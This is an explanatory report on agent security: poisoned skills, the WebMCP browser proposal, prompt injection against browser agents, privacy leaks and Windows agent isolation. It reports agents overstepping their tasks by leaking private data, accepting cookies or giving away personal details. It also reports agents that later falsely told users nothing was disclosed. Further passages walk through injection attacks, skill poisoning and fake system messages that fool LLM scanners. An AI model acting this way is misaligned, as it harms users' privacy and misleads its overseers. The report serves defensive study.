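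The skills registry skills.sh displays verdicts from outside auditors. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *pnpm* (2026), for example, rates a skill about using pnpm as safe, partly because it contains only documentation and no executable scripts. The skill may well be harmless, but the lack of scripts is a weak reason to think so, because an agent can also do harm by following instructions in documentation.

A single review can't establish that a skill is safe, because the pages it links to can change afterward. In one test, the security firm AIR published a deceptive skill that linked to legitimate documentation on a site AIR controlled. After several scanners had passed the skill, AIR replaced the linked page with instructions that collected data. Douglas reports that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, and also cites research that found vulnerabilities in a quarter of public skills, though a vulnerability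 can be an honest mistake.

In January 2026, researchers at SafeDep demonstrated a similar attack with a package. Their skill included a Python script that named a dependency without specifying a version. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), someone who writes such a skill can publish a malicious version of the dependency after the skill is reviewed, and the script will download that version the next time an agent runs it. The skill's own files never change, and the malware does not exist yet at the time of the review.

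Instructions are harder to scan than code. A program has to call particular functions to read a file or contact a server, and a scanner can at least list those calls. An author can phrase an instruction in many ways, and its effect depends on the agent, the user's request and whatever else the agent has read. For example, a legitimate deployment skill might tell an agent to read an access key and send it to the hosting company, and a malicious skill could use the same sentence with a different address.

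Prompt injection can mislead a scanner that uses a language model to interpret the instructions. Douglas reports that SentinelOne found a malicious program containing 38 fake system messages written to make an AI system abandon its analysis. The same trick could work in a skill, which is supposed to contain instructions.

Package managers are starting to handle skills as well. Since version 12.11, pnpm has had a command for reviewing skills alongside install scripts. Skill authors could prevent SafeDep's attack with almost no effort by fixing the exact version of every dependency. Fixing versions would not have stopped AIR, whose skill sent agents to a web page that its owner could change.

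## The WebMCP proposal for web pages to offer functions to agents

WebMCP is a proposed browser interface through which a web page offers named functions to an AI agent, so that the agent doesn't have to work out which buttons to press. Coding agents open websites to test pages they have just built, for example, and AI assistants in browsers shop and fill in forms for their users. Google and Microsoft engineers are developing the proposal in the W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group, which is an open forum. The group's draft, *WebMCP*, states that it is not a W3C standard.

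Chrome and Edge are testing WebMCP in an origin trial, which lets chosen websites use an unfinished browser feature with real visitors for a limited time. Apple's WebKit team, which builds Safari's engine, opposes the proposal. W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposals for their effect on the web as a whole, has published concerns but no decision.

### How agents operate a page today

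Some agents work from screenshots. The agent's software sends a screenshot of the page to a model, which replies with where to click. The software simulates the click and takes another screenshot. Other agents read the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements that the browser builds from the page's code. An agent can also read the accessibility tree, a simplified version that browsers produce for screen readers, which lists each link, button and field with its name and role. Many agents combine these methods.

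Screenshots, the DOM and the accessibility tree can all fail agents on ordinary pages. InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* explains that a late-loading advert can move a button after the agent takes a screenshot but before it clicks. Processing screenshots also takes time and many tokens. The DOM of a shop page may contain thousands of elements, most of them irrelevant to the task. The accessibility tree is shorter, but it depends on how carefully the developer labelled the page. If the "add to cart" button is an image without a label, the tree records only that there is a button.

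### A shop page that offers a function

Suppose a shoe shop wants agents to be able to put shoes in a customer's cart. Its developer could add this JavaScript to the page:

```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "add_to_cart",
  description: "Add a pair of shoes to the customer's cart.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      productId: { type: "string" },
      size: { type: "number" }
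    },
    required: ["productId", "size"]
  },
  execute: async ({ productId, size }) => {
    await cart.add(productId, size);
    return "Added to cart";
  }
});
```

This is WebMCP's imperative form, which Google documents in Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*. A purchase would then go like this:

1. The customer opens the page, and the page's code registers the function, or tool, with the browser.
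2. The customer asks the agent for the shoes in size 42. The agent requests the page's list of tools from the browser and receives each tool's name, description and input schema. The schema specifies which inputs the tool accepts, in a format called JSON Schema.
3. The agent's model chooses add_to_cart and fills in the size and the product's ID, which it may have got from a search tool on the same page.
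4. The browser runs the "execute" function inside the page. The function has the customer's login and cart, just as it would if the customer had clicked the button.
5. The function returns a short text, which the agent reads before deciding what to do next.

The developer can also label a tool as read-only, or as having serious consequences, such as making a payment, so the browser can ask the customer first. A page can add and remove tools as its state changes, for example by offering a checkout tool only when the cart has items in it. But an agent has to open a site to find out whether it has any tools, according to Chrome for Developers (2026).

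Brosset (2026), who works on Microsoft's Edge browser, explains that WebMCP borrows only the way of describing a tool from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and leaves communication with the agent to the browser. Despite its name, it isn't a version of MCP. An MCP server normally runs on a company's own machines. According to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*, an online shop would have to recreate the customer's login and cart there, while a WebMCP tool can use the ones already in the page.

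### The HTML form of the same idea

WebMCP also has a declarative form, in which the developer adds attributes to an ordinary HTML form instead of writing JavaScript:

```
<form toolname="search_shoes"
      tooldescription="Search the shop for shoes by name">
  <label>Name <input name="query"></label>
  <button>Search</button>
</form>
```

*Declarative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) explains that the browser turns the form's fields into the tool's inputs. When an agent calls the tool, the browser fills in the fields on the screen and waits for the user to check and submit the form. Another attribute, toolautosubmit, lets the agent submit the form itself, according to MCPcat's *Build declarative WebMCP tools with HTML form attributes*.

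The declarative form takes less work and shows the user what the agent has entered. It suits searches, bookings and support requests, but not tasks such as filtering products that are already on the page.

The imperative interface has changed several times. Early drafts called it window.agent, and by early 2026 it was navigator.modelContext. Google's notice of the origin trial in May still used that name, but by September the interface had moved to document.modelContext, according to *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026). The move makes sense because tools belong to a page, and in JavaScript "document" represents the current page while "navigator" represents the browser. Sites that had adopted the old name had to change their code, as did sites that used three functions the group removed in the spring.

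### Speed, cost and accuracy

The most detailed benchmark comes from nekuda. The company offers a WebMCP plugin, according to Ora's *nekuda.ai WebMCP audit* (2026), so it has an interest in the result. Its *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) tested agents on 49 tasks across eight websites, in 2,352 runs. The tasks included finding a price and booking a haircut. The benchmark compared ten methods, each combining a model, the software around it and a way of using the page.

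| How the agent used the page | Success rate | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebMCP (five methods) | 97–98% | $0.004–0.011 | 7–8 seconds |
| DOM and screenshots (one method) | 94% | $0.091 | 24 seconds |
| Screenshots only (three methods) | 86–91% | $0.020–0.108 | 23–45 seconds |
| Accessibility tree (one method) | 84% | $0.026 | 22 seconds |

WebMCP's cost advantage grew with the length of the task, because an agent that reads the page has to read it again after every step. WebMCP was 6 times cheaper for questions that took one or two steps and almost 12 times cheaper for transactions of 8 to 15 steps.

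WebMCP's advantage in accuracy disappeared on those long transactions, though there were only four of them. It succeeded in 15 of the 20 combinations of task and method, compared with 16 for the other ways of using a page. All five WebMCP methods failed the same task, probably because a tool on that site was missing or faulty. An agent that can also click through the page could try clicking instead.

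Other reported figures come with less detail. In an August comment to the TAG, Farolino (2026), who works on WebMCP at Google, said that studies by independent developers had found that WebMCP used 3 to 8 times fewer tokens and was 4 to 5 times faster than operating the page. Farolino added that Google and Microsoft had found it much better for Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge, but gave no measurements. InfoQ quotes a developer who tests web applications with agents and reported that WebMCP used about 90% fewer tokens than repeated screenshots, which were also among the methods that used the most tokens in nekuda's results.

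None of these figures include the work of building and maintaining the tools. In a trial notice published by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, Google acknowledges that sites may have to duplicate functions their buttons already provide. It hopes that most tools will be thin wrappers around existing code.

InfoQ also points out that a tool can carry out the wrong action without returning an error. If a shop's refund tool works but its refund policy is out of date, the agent will issue refunds that the shop no longer allows. A person using the ordinary page might notice the problem.

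### Use during the origin trial

By late August, OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products, according to *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI supports it in ChatGPT's built-in browser. Yoav Weiss, who is deploying it on Shopify's storefronts, told the W3C TAG in its public review that they already had tools to search the catalogue, manage orders, switch between product variants and look up a shop's policies (W3C TAG, *Incubation*, 2026).

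In August, Farolino told the TAG that developers in Chrome's trial had registered imperative tools about 172 million times and declarative tools about 20,000 times, a ratio of about 8,600 to 1. In the notes from a meeting the day before, the declarative figure is "a couple million", and the note-taker missed the imperative one. With a declarative count of two million, the ratio would be about 86 to 1.

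Farolino took the counts as a sign that developers are far more interested in the imperative form. They probably are, but the counts exaggerate the difference if a few large platforms produced most of the registrations. A page registers its tools each time someone loads it, so one busy shop can add thousands of registrations a day even if no agent calls its tools. Marcos Cáceres, a TAG member who also contributed to WebKit's position, offered another explanation, which was that JavaScript developers will use a JavaScript interface if someone gives them one.

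### Whether better HTML would be enough

WebKit announced its opposition on 11 June, according to *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (Osman, 2026). WebKit mainly argues that if an agent can't use a page, "that is a gap in the page's own semantics", the part of the code that says what each element is for. It would close the gap in HTML and ARIA, a set of attributes that describe a page's elements to assistive technology such as screen readers. In *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, Grigsby (2026) quotes the argument and wants W3C to make it a design principle. If the shoe shop put a proper label on its cart button, for example, blind customers would benefit as well as agents.

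Weiss replied that HTML can't have a built-in element for everything a website does. Defining even a standard "add to cart" button could take years, and a photo editor would need quite different functions from a shop. Weiss favors adding some common actions to HTML later, alongside WebMCP. Idan Levin of nekuda argued that better labels would help an agent understand a page, but the agent would still have to go through the slow cycle of reading, clicking and reading again. If HTML described actions fully enough to avoid that cycle, with typed inputs and results, it would effectively be another version of WebMCP.

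In reply, Farolino pointed to Apple's own Siri. It controls Mac applications through App Intents, where each application declares the actions it offers, much as a page does in imperative WebMCP. Mac applications are known for good accessibility, yet Apple built a separate interface for Siri. This is a good argument against the view that semantics alone are enough, although Apple reviews many of the applications it distributes and nobody reviews websites that way.

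nekuda's results give each side some support. When the task was to list the services a studio offers, the agent that used the accessibility tree succeeded every time, at about the same cost as WebMCP, while all 15 screenshot runs failed. When the task was to book a haircut at the same studio, the accessibility-tree agent succeeded in only three of six attempts and typically took almost three minutes. The WebMCP agents succeeded in 20 of 21 attempts and typically took 9 to 15 seconds. Existing semantics were therefore good enough for reading that page but not for acting on it.

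The benchmark did not test WebKit's proposal, however, which is to improve the semantics first. Someone could test it by giving the same sites better HTML and ARIA and running the accessibility-tree agent again. Farolino has asked the TAG for evidence that better HTML would be a sufficient alternative, and this experiment would provide evidence for or against that.

WebKit also doubts that tools would be reliable. An agent chooses a tool by its name and description, and Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the draft's acknowledgment that nothing guarantees the description is true. The 97% success rate is evidence that agents can choose well when descriptions are honest, but it doesn't measure how they do when descriptions are dishonest. A button's label can be false too, but a person watching the screen may see what the button did.

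### Functions that users can't see

On 26 October the TAG posted an interim comment, which it said was not a resolution. It accepted that agents can be slow, brittle and expensive on today's pages and that WebMCP addresses this. Its first concern was that WebMCP creates a description of the page only for agents, which people and screen readers might not be able to reach. This could lead to a "web for agents" made of sites that nobody can use with a mouse or keyboard. Users might also have to ask the agent which tools a page has.

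Declarative WebMCP tools fill in a form on the screen, but imperative tools can run any code without showing anything on the page. Google's documentation nevertheless describes tools in general as running visibly on the page, so that users can trust the result. One of Google's examples looks up a customer's orders and returns the answer to the agent as text. A shop could also offer agents a discount that isn't shown on the page.

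The proposal has been unclear about whether assistive technology should use the tools. An early draft of the specification lists assistive technology among the software that can call the tools, but WebKit quotes another part of the proposal as saying that WebMCP is not designed for it. Andrew Nolan, who helped write the original proposal, told the TAG that other technologies could use the interface but that it was mainly for agents.

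Matthew Atkinson, a TAG member who focuses on accessibility, said that many people with mild or moderate impairments never discover the features that would help them, and that an agent could find those features for them. But he also said that some developers already put text for agents into ARIA attributes, where screen-reader users may have to listen to it.

Some TAG members also fear that developers will stop maintaining accessible HTML once agents no longer depend on it. They want the group to finish the declarative form before browsers ship the imperative one. Atkinson noted that web standards usually begin with a simple declarative feature that covers most needs and add a more complex programming interface later.

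Farolino answered that important parts of the web started as programming interfaces, including service workers, which let a site's code run in the background. Many tasks, such as adding an overlay in a picture editor, also don't fit a form. Sarah Drasner, who also supports the proposal, said sites such as Instacart had reported that the declarative form didn't work well with how they manage their data.

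One TAG member suggested a compromise in which developers experiment with the imperative form and W3C later adds the most successful patterns to HTML. This would answer Weiss's objection that nobody can define all the actions in advance. But the compromise would not help disabled users in the meantime, and browsers would have to support two systems afterwards.

Others asked why agents need the page at all. Cáceres suggested that a site could link to a separate service description, so an agent could use the service without interacting with the page people see. Liad Yosef, another participant, replied that this suits agents working alone, whereas WebMCP is for an agent that helps someone with a page they already have open. The shoe shop might reasonably want to support both kinds of agent.

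### The model, the schema and the name

The TAG's other concerns are more technical. Success with WebMCP still depends on the model, the schema and the wording of the descriptions. Cáceres warned that developers might tune their wording to one company's model, which would put other models at a disadvantage. Cáceres also cited a demonstration in which the developer had written a field's minimum and maximum values into the prompt text, although HTML has attributes for them that a browser can enforce.

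A related problem is that a small model running on the user's device may not support the language of a shop's tool descriptions. An imperative tool uses the page's language setting, which the developer can't change for a single tool. A declarative tool uses the language of its own form, so a developer can correctly mark French and Arabic forms on the same page.

Some TAG members object to JSON Schema because no other feature built into the web uses it, and because W3C has no working relationship with the organisation that maintains it. If that organisation changed the format, browser makers would have to decide whether to adopt the change. Farolino's general answer is that AI companies have already settled on similar tool descriptions through MCP, and that strengthening HTML's version would produce much the same thing.

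The TAG also asked whether there was still time to rename the proposal, perhaps to "Tools", because it has little to do with MCP. According to Cáceres, the proposal's explanatory document describes the name as misleading. Unofficial polyfills, guides and courses already use the name, but changing it would be easier now than after the feature ships.

### Mozilla's position and the months after Dublin

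Mozilla has been more open to WebMCP than Apple. In June one of its reviewers proposed a neutral position. By August, according to Farolino, Mozilla agreed that agents seem to need something beyond HTML semantics, and supported the imperative form in particular, provided some changes were made. In October Farolino wrote that Google was working closely with Mozilla to make those changes and gain its support. Both of Farolino's accounts come from Google, which has a reason to emphasise agreement. Mozilla had not yet published a new position.

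Mozilla's support would weaken the objection that WebMCP is a project of two companies whose browsers both run on Chromium, but it would not resolve Apple's objections. WebDX's *document.modelContext*, a page that tracks browser support, lists eight of them and describes the current design as very unlikely to work in every major browser. In June, Farolino asked WebKit whether it would accept WebMCP with only the declarative form, and what might make the imperative form acceptable. Osman reported in mid-June that both questions were still open.

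Farolino asked the TAG to wait for Mozilla's new position and W3C's annual conference in Dublin before deciding. The community group had scheduled a meeting there for 27 October, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). The TAG agreed to take both into account and planned a separate document on the security, privacy and delegation problems of agents that browse the web. As of 24 November, its review thread contained no resolution and no new position from Mozilla.

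WebMCP has not moved to a W3C working group, which it would have to do to become a standard. In June there was a proposal to add it to the existing machine learning group's plans. In September a TAG member said a W3C staff member was trying to form a new group on how web pages communicate with agents. The unofficial guide still described WebMCP as a community group draft on 20 November.

Google can ship WebMCP without these decisions. In its May notice, it planned a trial from Chrome 149 to Chrome 156, with general release in Chrome 157, and rated as low the risk that other browsers would not adopt it. On 26 November, its developer guide still described WebMCP as a trial, while documenting additions for Chrome 159 and 160. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026), dated 2 December, also directs sites to the trial. If Google releases WebMCP while ChatGPT and Shopify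 already rely on it, later changes will break working shops, so the TAG's concerns will be much harder to address.

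## How browsers limit what an agent can do

A browser agent usually works with its user's logins, whether it calls a WebMCP tool or clicks the buttons on a page. If the user has signed in to a bank and an email account, the agent may be able to use both. Browsers have strong rules to keep code in hostile pages away from those accounts, but the rules don't cover an agent that reads several pages and remembers them. Browser makers are now adding limits for agents. The most dependable limits restrict which sites an agent can reach, but they can't protect a user whose task needs both a private site and an untrusted one.

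### Why the same-origin policy doesn't contain an agent

Under the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995 according to the University of Washington, a browser normally lets a script read a page's data only if the script and the data have the same origin. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port number in a page's address, and the browser attaches one to every script and every piece of page data. If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and a hostile site in another, the hostile site's scripts can't read the account balance. The hostile site may be able to display the bank's page inside its own page, using an iframe, but its scripts still can't read what the iframe contains.

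The same-origin policy has never stopped users from copying text from one site and pasting it into another, because browsers treat that as the user's own decision. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that an agent can do the same, because it keeps a history of the pages it has read and can later type something from one site into a form on another. The browser doesn't block this because no script has tried to read another site's data.

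### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and W3C (2025) applied the term to browser agents when it announced a conference session about them. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but some attacks don't need private data. The session's minutes, W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), record a participant's example of an attack that changes the settings on someone's router.

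Suppose a user asks an agent to check when a prescription will arrive and then answer a question on a public forum. Someone has posted a comment under the question telling AI assistants to include details of the user's latest order in their reply. The agent still has the pharmacy page in its history, so if it follows the comment, it will post the name of the medicine for anyone to read.

| Defence | Effect in this example | What it removes |
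|---|---|---|
| A fresh history for each job | The agent no longer has the order details when it reads the forum | Private data |
| A list of sites the task may touch | None, because the request needs both sites | Nothing here; private data if the user had asked only for the forum reply |
| A filter for injected instructions | The agent doesn't act on the comment, if the filter recognises it | Untrusted content |
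| A label marking comments as untrusted | The agent reads the comment with a warning attached | Nothing for certain |
| A separate check on planned actions | The browser blocks the reply, if the check finds that it doesn't fit the request | The way out |
| Confirmation by the user | The user can read the reply and stop it | The way out, unless the user approves without reading |

### Chrome's defences

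*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google limits Chrome's Gemini-based agent to two lists of origins for each task. The agent can read pages from origins on one list, and can also click and type on pages from origins on the other. Chrome hides iframes from the agent if they come from any other origin. When the agent tries to visit a new site, a separate component decides whether the site is relevant to the task. That component doesn't see page content, so injected text can't influence it directly. Any web address the model writes itself must be a known public one, because the agent could otherwise leak a secret by including it in an address it visits.

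These lists would protect the user's bank account while the agent worked on the forum, since neither job involves the bank. They would also limit where stolen data could go. However, Chrome's first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent can act. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) adds that it isn't clear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

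A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the agent plans and can veto it. It receives only a description of the action, not the page, which again protects it from injected text. This should work well against a forum comment with instructions to buy something. It may work less well in the pharmacy example, because the user did ask the agent to post a reply. The critic would need the text of the reply and would have to detect that the medicine didn't belong in it.

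Chrome asks the user for permission before its agent opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. The model never receives the password. The agent is also supposed to pause before it buys something or sends a message. Another model scans each page the agent visits for injected instructions. The user can follow the agent's steps in a log, and Chrome's browsing history marks the pages the agent opened, according to Berschadski (2026) in *Future Mode Part 2*.

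In June, Google (2026) published similar advice for other developers whose agents use WebMCP. It recommends "spotlighting", which means marking untrusted text so that the model treats it as data. A developer can put the text between special markers, but an attacker who guesses the closing marker can make the rest look trustworthy. Converting the text to Base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, prevents this but takes about a third more tokens. The model still has to decode and understand the text, so it might follow an instruction in it anyway. Google accepts that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model, so it also recommends fixed limits.

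### Firefox's narrower design

Mozilla's Firefox gives its AI assistant much less access. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers in January and February 2026, Firefox's assistant received a page's text only after the user clicked a button to summarise the page. Firefox left out all iframes, even those from the same site, and the assistant didn't seem able to click or type on the page. An injected instruction might still distort a summary, but the assistant couldn't post the result anywhere.

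Firefox avoids most of the problem by leaving out most of the abilities that make a browser agent useful. For example, its assistant couldn't have answered the forum question. Chrome tries to keep those abilities and contain the risk, so its design depends on several components working correctly.

In the same tests, the agents in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Claude for Chrome all read iframes from other origins. The Chrome result fits Parker's statement that the first version didn't yet track which sites the agent could read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed a data theft only on Atlas, OpenAI's browser. A hostile page got the agent to summarise an iframe from another site and enter the summary into a form, which then submitted itself. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full prompt injection attack. On their website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution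 with Claude for Chrome because it is a browser extension and can add its own code to pages.

### How often attacks succeed

Wang and colleagues tested attacks similar to the pharmacy example. In each run, an agent handled private information on an imitation site, such as a bank or an airline, then did an ordinary task on another imitation site that contained an injected instruction. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact data the attacker wanted. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs.

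Atlas leaked data more often when the attacker controlled more of the page. It did so in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker had written the whole form, and in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, where the attacker could only post an issue or a comment. The researchers had to operate Atlas by hand and ran each pairing of sites only three times, so the overall rate is more reliable than the rate for any one pairing.

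WebSentinel, one of five tested detectors that look for injected instructions, missed at most 1% of contaminated pages but wrongly flagged between 6% and 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. DataSentinel, another of the five, raised no false alarms on clean pages from X and Discord but missed every contaminated page that imitated those sites. A browser that blocked every page its detector flagged would therefore either stop many ordinary tasks or miss many attacks.

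The study's defence, SOPGuard, extends the same-origin policy to the agent. It labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from. If the agent rewrites or summarises the text, the new version keeps the labels of its sources. When the agent tries to type labelled text into a site with a different origin, the browser stops and asks the user. In an open-source browser, SOPGuard reduced the rate of unauthorised leaks to zero and made tasks 2% to 6% slower.

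That zero doesn't measure how often people would approve an attack, because the study counts any transfer the user approves as authorised. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers usually approved a plainly dangerous command. A warning that names the pharmacy and the forum might be easier to judge, but users who see many such warnings could stop reading them.

### Leaks without an attacker

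Agents also reveal private information when nobody tries to trick them. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) ran 9,760 sessions with six models. The user first told the agent not to tell any site about their other accounts or personal details. The agent then learned a private fact on one site and did a task on another. There it could choose an option that matched the fact or a general option that worked equally well.

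In one scenario, the agent read a membership record and then registered the user for a community event. It could register the user through their organisation, such as a trade union, or without naming one. Agents chose the matching organisation in 90.3% of sessions, which revealed the user's membership to the event's website. Across all scenarios, agents revealed the secret in 61.1% of sessions. In about a third of those, the agent later told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

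Leaks are probably less frequent in everyday use, because the test pages offered an option for each possible secret and ordinary pages seldom do. But the result exposes a gap in SOPGuard, which checks the text an agent types, because an agent can choose the trade union with only a click.

An earlier study by Brave, which makes a browser, and university researchers found similar leaks on real shopping sites. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 180 shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay, with background material that mixed relevant and irrelevant personal details. For example, an agent looking for glucose test strips might also be told that the user was divorced. If it clicked on divorce party supplies, the shop could infer the divorce. Over 1,080 runs, agents revealed irrelevant details about five times as often through clicks and other actions as through typed text.

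Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* found that instructing agents to protect privacy didn't stop them from oversharing and sometimes made it worse. Removing the irrelevant details beforehand raised task success by up to 17.9%. The researchers did this by hand, and a browser would need a way to decide which details are relevant. The agents used GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, which are now old models, but AgentTell found the same kind of leak seven months later.

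Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, looked at a wider range of failures. They took 15 measurements of eight commercial agents and found 30 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every agent. They counted only risks that a person using the underlying browser directly wouldn't face. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices* gives some of the details:

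- Six agents showed no warning when they opened a known phishing test page.
- Four accepted all cookies in at least one test, although refusing them was just as easy.
- Three gave a site personal information that the task didn't require, and three gave it when the site withheld content until they did.
- One used a browser that was 16 major versions out of date.

Many of these are ordinary engineering faults, and the companies may have fixed some of them since 2025. Developers can update an outdated browser or restore a missing phishing warning. An agent that gives away personal data to finish its task is harder to correct, because it has to judge when the user would rather it stopped.

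### Which defences W3C could standardise

Limits based on origins are the best candidates for standardization, because browsers already identify origins the same way and testers can check whether a browser enforces a limit. The security firm Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents (*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, 2026). Google's Johann Hofmann told W3C's machine learning group that the trust model would be easier if agents couldn't act across origins (W3C minutes, 2025). But a complete ban would prevent useful tasks, such as collecting ingredients from a recipe site and ordering them from a shop.

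SOPGuard's approach would allow such tasks, but it would be harder to standardise because it relies on the agent's own model to identify which sources a new piece of text came from, and weaker models make more mistakes. A standard could avoid relying on the model by treating everything the agent writes as if it came from every site in its history, but users would then see many needless warnings.

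Labels are easier to standardise, and the WebMCP trial already includes some. Google's advice for websites (2026) describes a label that marks a tool's output as untrusted, which a shop could use when it returns customer reviews. This helps an honest site whose visitors post malicious text, but labels do little against a malicious site, which can leave this one off or mark a purchase as read-only.

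Honest sites may also have reasons to misuse labels. In the W3C session, a participant who works with publishers said that a publisher opposed to AI crawling would want to mark all its articles untrusted and all its ads trusted. Another argued that labels that only steer agents away from sensitive content help defenders more than attackers, since an attacker will find that content anyway. A third answered that a small shop could label its real price unsafe and offer agents a "safe" button with a higher price. A browser could obey labels that add restrictions and ignore labels that remove them, but the shop could still hide its real price.

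A standard for confirmation needs to specify who asks the user, because an agent can click "yes" itself if the website displays the question. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes agents that grant access to an account after encountering injected text, although the user's task only involved reading. W3C could require the browser to ask in a prompt outside the page that the agent cannot control, and could list the actions that always need the user's answer. Critics and detectors would be much harder to standardise because each vendor uses its own model and changes it often, but W3C could still publish shared tests for them.

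### Whether to wait for a solution

Some participants in the W3C session doubted that new web features could solve the problem. One described a shop that uses injected text to make an agent choose a slightly more expensive product. The agent stays on a permitted site and within the user's price limit, so it breaks no rule. If millions of people use the same agent, a trick that works on one person's agent may work on everyone's. Another participant thought developers should address many of these problems by building better-behaved agents.

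Others would rather keep agents away from the web platform until someone solves prompt injection. Jones (2026) came close to this position in February on W3C's public security mailing list, arguing that the WebMCP interface would make any browser that supported it a privacy and security "nightmare". At the time, the security section of WebMCP's explanatory document contained little more than a note that there were issues to consider and an invitation to contribute. Hofmann replied to Jones by offering to discuss how WebMCP affects the web's threat model.

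Agents already read and click through ordinary pages, so rejecting WebMCP would not keep them off the web. The objection is stronger against giving an agent all of its user's logins by default. Browser makers could withhold that access until their limits on agents work, and Firefox already offers some AI features without it.

A proposal from the W3C session seems more practical than waiting or relying on better models. It would put a fixed "outer envelope" around each task, limiting which sites the agent can act on and where it can paste data or use saved passwords. Models would handle the remaining risks within those limits. For example, a shop might still sell the user an overpriced sweater, but it couldn't make the agent read the user's email.

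### What a browser owes its user

On 22 October 2026 the TAG published W3C's *User Agents* (2026), a note on the duties of software that interacts with websites for a person. It covers ordinary browsers and also AI systems that browse or act on a user's behalf. It sets out three duties:

- Protection means that visiting a page should be safe, and that sites should learn no more about the user than necessary.
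- Honesty means that the software explains what it does. If it acts in ways the user can't easily observe, it should show the sources it used, the actions it took and the results.
- Loyalty means putting the user's interests before those of the software's maker or anyone else.

By these standards, an agent that accepts all cookies to finish sooner fails in its duty of protection. One that reveals its user's trade union membership and then denies doing so fails in honesty as well. An agent that favours shops that pay its maker would fail in loyalty, even if it never leaks anything.

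The note has no binding force, and neither W3C nor its members have endorsed it. The note leaves it to standards to turn the duties into specific requirements. *The W3C TAG Meeting in London, March 2026* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the TAG, while discussing the duties, asked how to hold vendors accountable for choices that depart from them. The published note doesn't provide a way to do so.

When the TAG commented on WebMCP on 26 October, it planned to cover the problems specific to agentic browsing in a separate finding. No draft appears to have been published yet.

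## How operating systems separate agents from their users

Coding agents do most of their work outside the browser, where the browser's limits on agents don't apply. They run commands on the user's computer with the user's permissions. Microsoft has designed separate Windows accounts for agents, but they are optional and most coding agents don't use them. Coding agents rely more on sandboxes, and each agent's maker decides whether to turn one on.

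### The inherited rule

Desktop operating systems inherited their permissions from machines that several people shared, so the permissions mainly protect one person's files from another person. Each file has an owner and a list of who may read or change it. When someone starts a program, the system gives the program that person's identity and checks that identity whenever the program opens a file. Any program it starts gets the same identity. An agent started from a terminal, and any test script or package the agent runs, can therefore read the user's tax returns, browser cookies and SSH keys (files used to log in to other computers).

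The rule was weak before agents existed. Notes from Rutgers University give the example of a game from an unknown developer, which might upload the player's files or change the computer's settings. But a game's code stays the same between updates, so a security company can study a copy. An agent writes new commands for every task, and anything it reads can influence them.

### A separate Windows account

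Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) set out a different arrangement in October 2025. Its first user was Copilot Actions, an experimental assistant that clicks and types in Windows applications. Suppose someone asks it to sort the receipts in their Documents folder:

1. An administrator turns on a setting for experimental agent features. It is off by default, and turning it on affects everyone who uses the computer.
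2. Windows creates a standard account for the agent, without administrator rights.
3. The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop and only a limited view of the user's.
4. When the agent needs the receipts, Windows asks the user for permission. If the user agrees, the agent's account gains access to the folder, much as a relative's account would.
5. The agent's applications run under its own account. The user can watch, take over or withdraw the access later.

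Agents that integrate with Windows must also be digitally signed by a trusted source, so that Windows can block any that turn out to be malicious. A signature identifies an agent's maker but doesn't help against prompt injection, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions still has a valid signature.

Windows treats the agent as another user. According to Microsoft (2025), users who tried to shut down the PC during a Copilot task in the preview could see a warning that someone else was still using it.

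The folder permissions cover Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos as a group, so a user can't share Documents without also sharing Pictures. At first, turning on the setting opened all six folders to agents. By December 2025, users of newer preview versions could choose for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. Agents can also open any folder that every account on the computer can open.

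A separate account also makes the computer's records more useful, because the agent's actions appear under a different name from the user's. If an agent deletes a file under its user's account, Windows attributes the deletion to the user. Under Microsoft's principles, agents should also log their activities, and Windows should be able to verify those activities with a tamper-evident record. Such a log could show that the agent deleted a file at 14:02. To find out whether the user or a malicious web page had prompted the deletion, an investigator would also need a record of what the agent had read.

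### From announcement to release

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit that developers build into their agents. The developer lists the files and network addresses that a piece of code may use, and the operating system enforces the list.

MXC offers two main kinds of separation on Windows. Session isolation runs the agent under its own account, as in the 2025 design, and suits long tasks that run while the user works. Process isolation runs a program in the user's session but restricts what it can reach. Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because it is fast.

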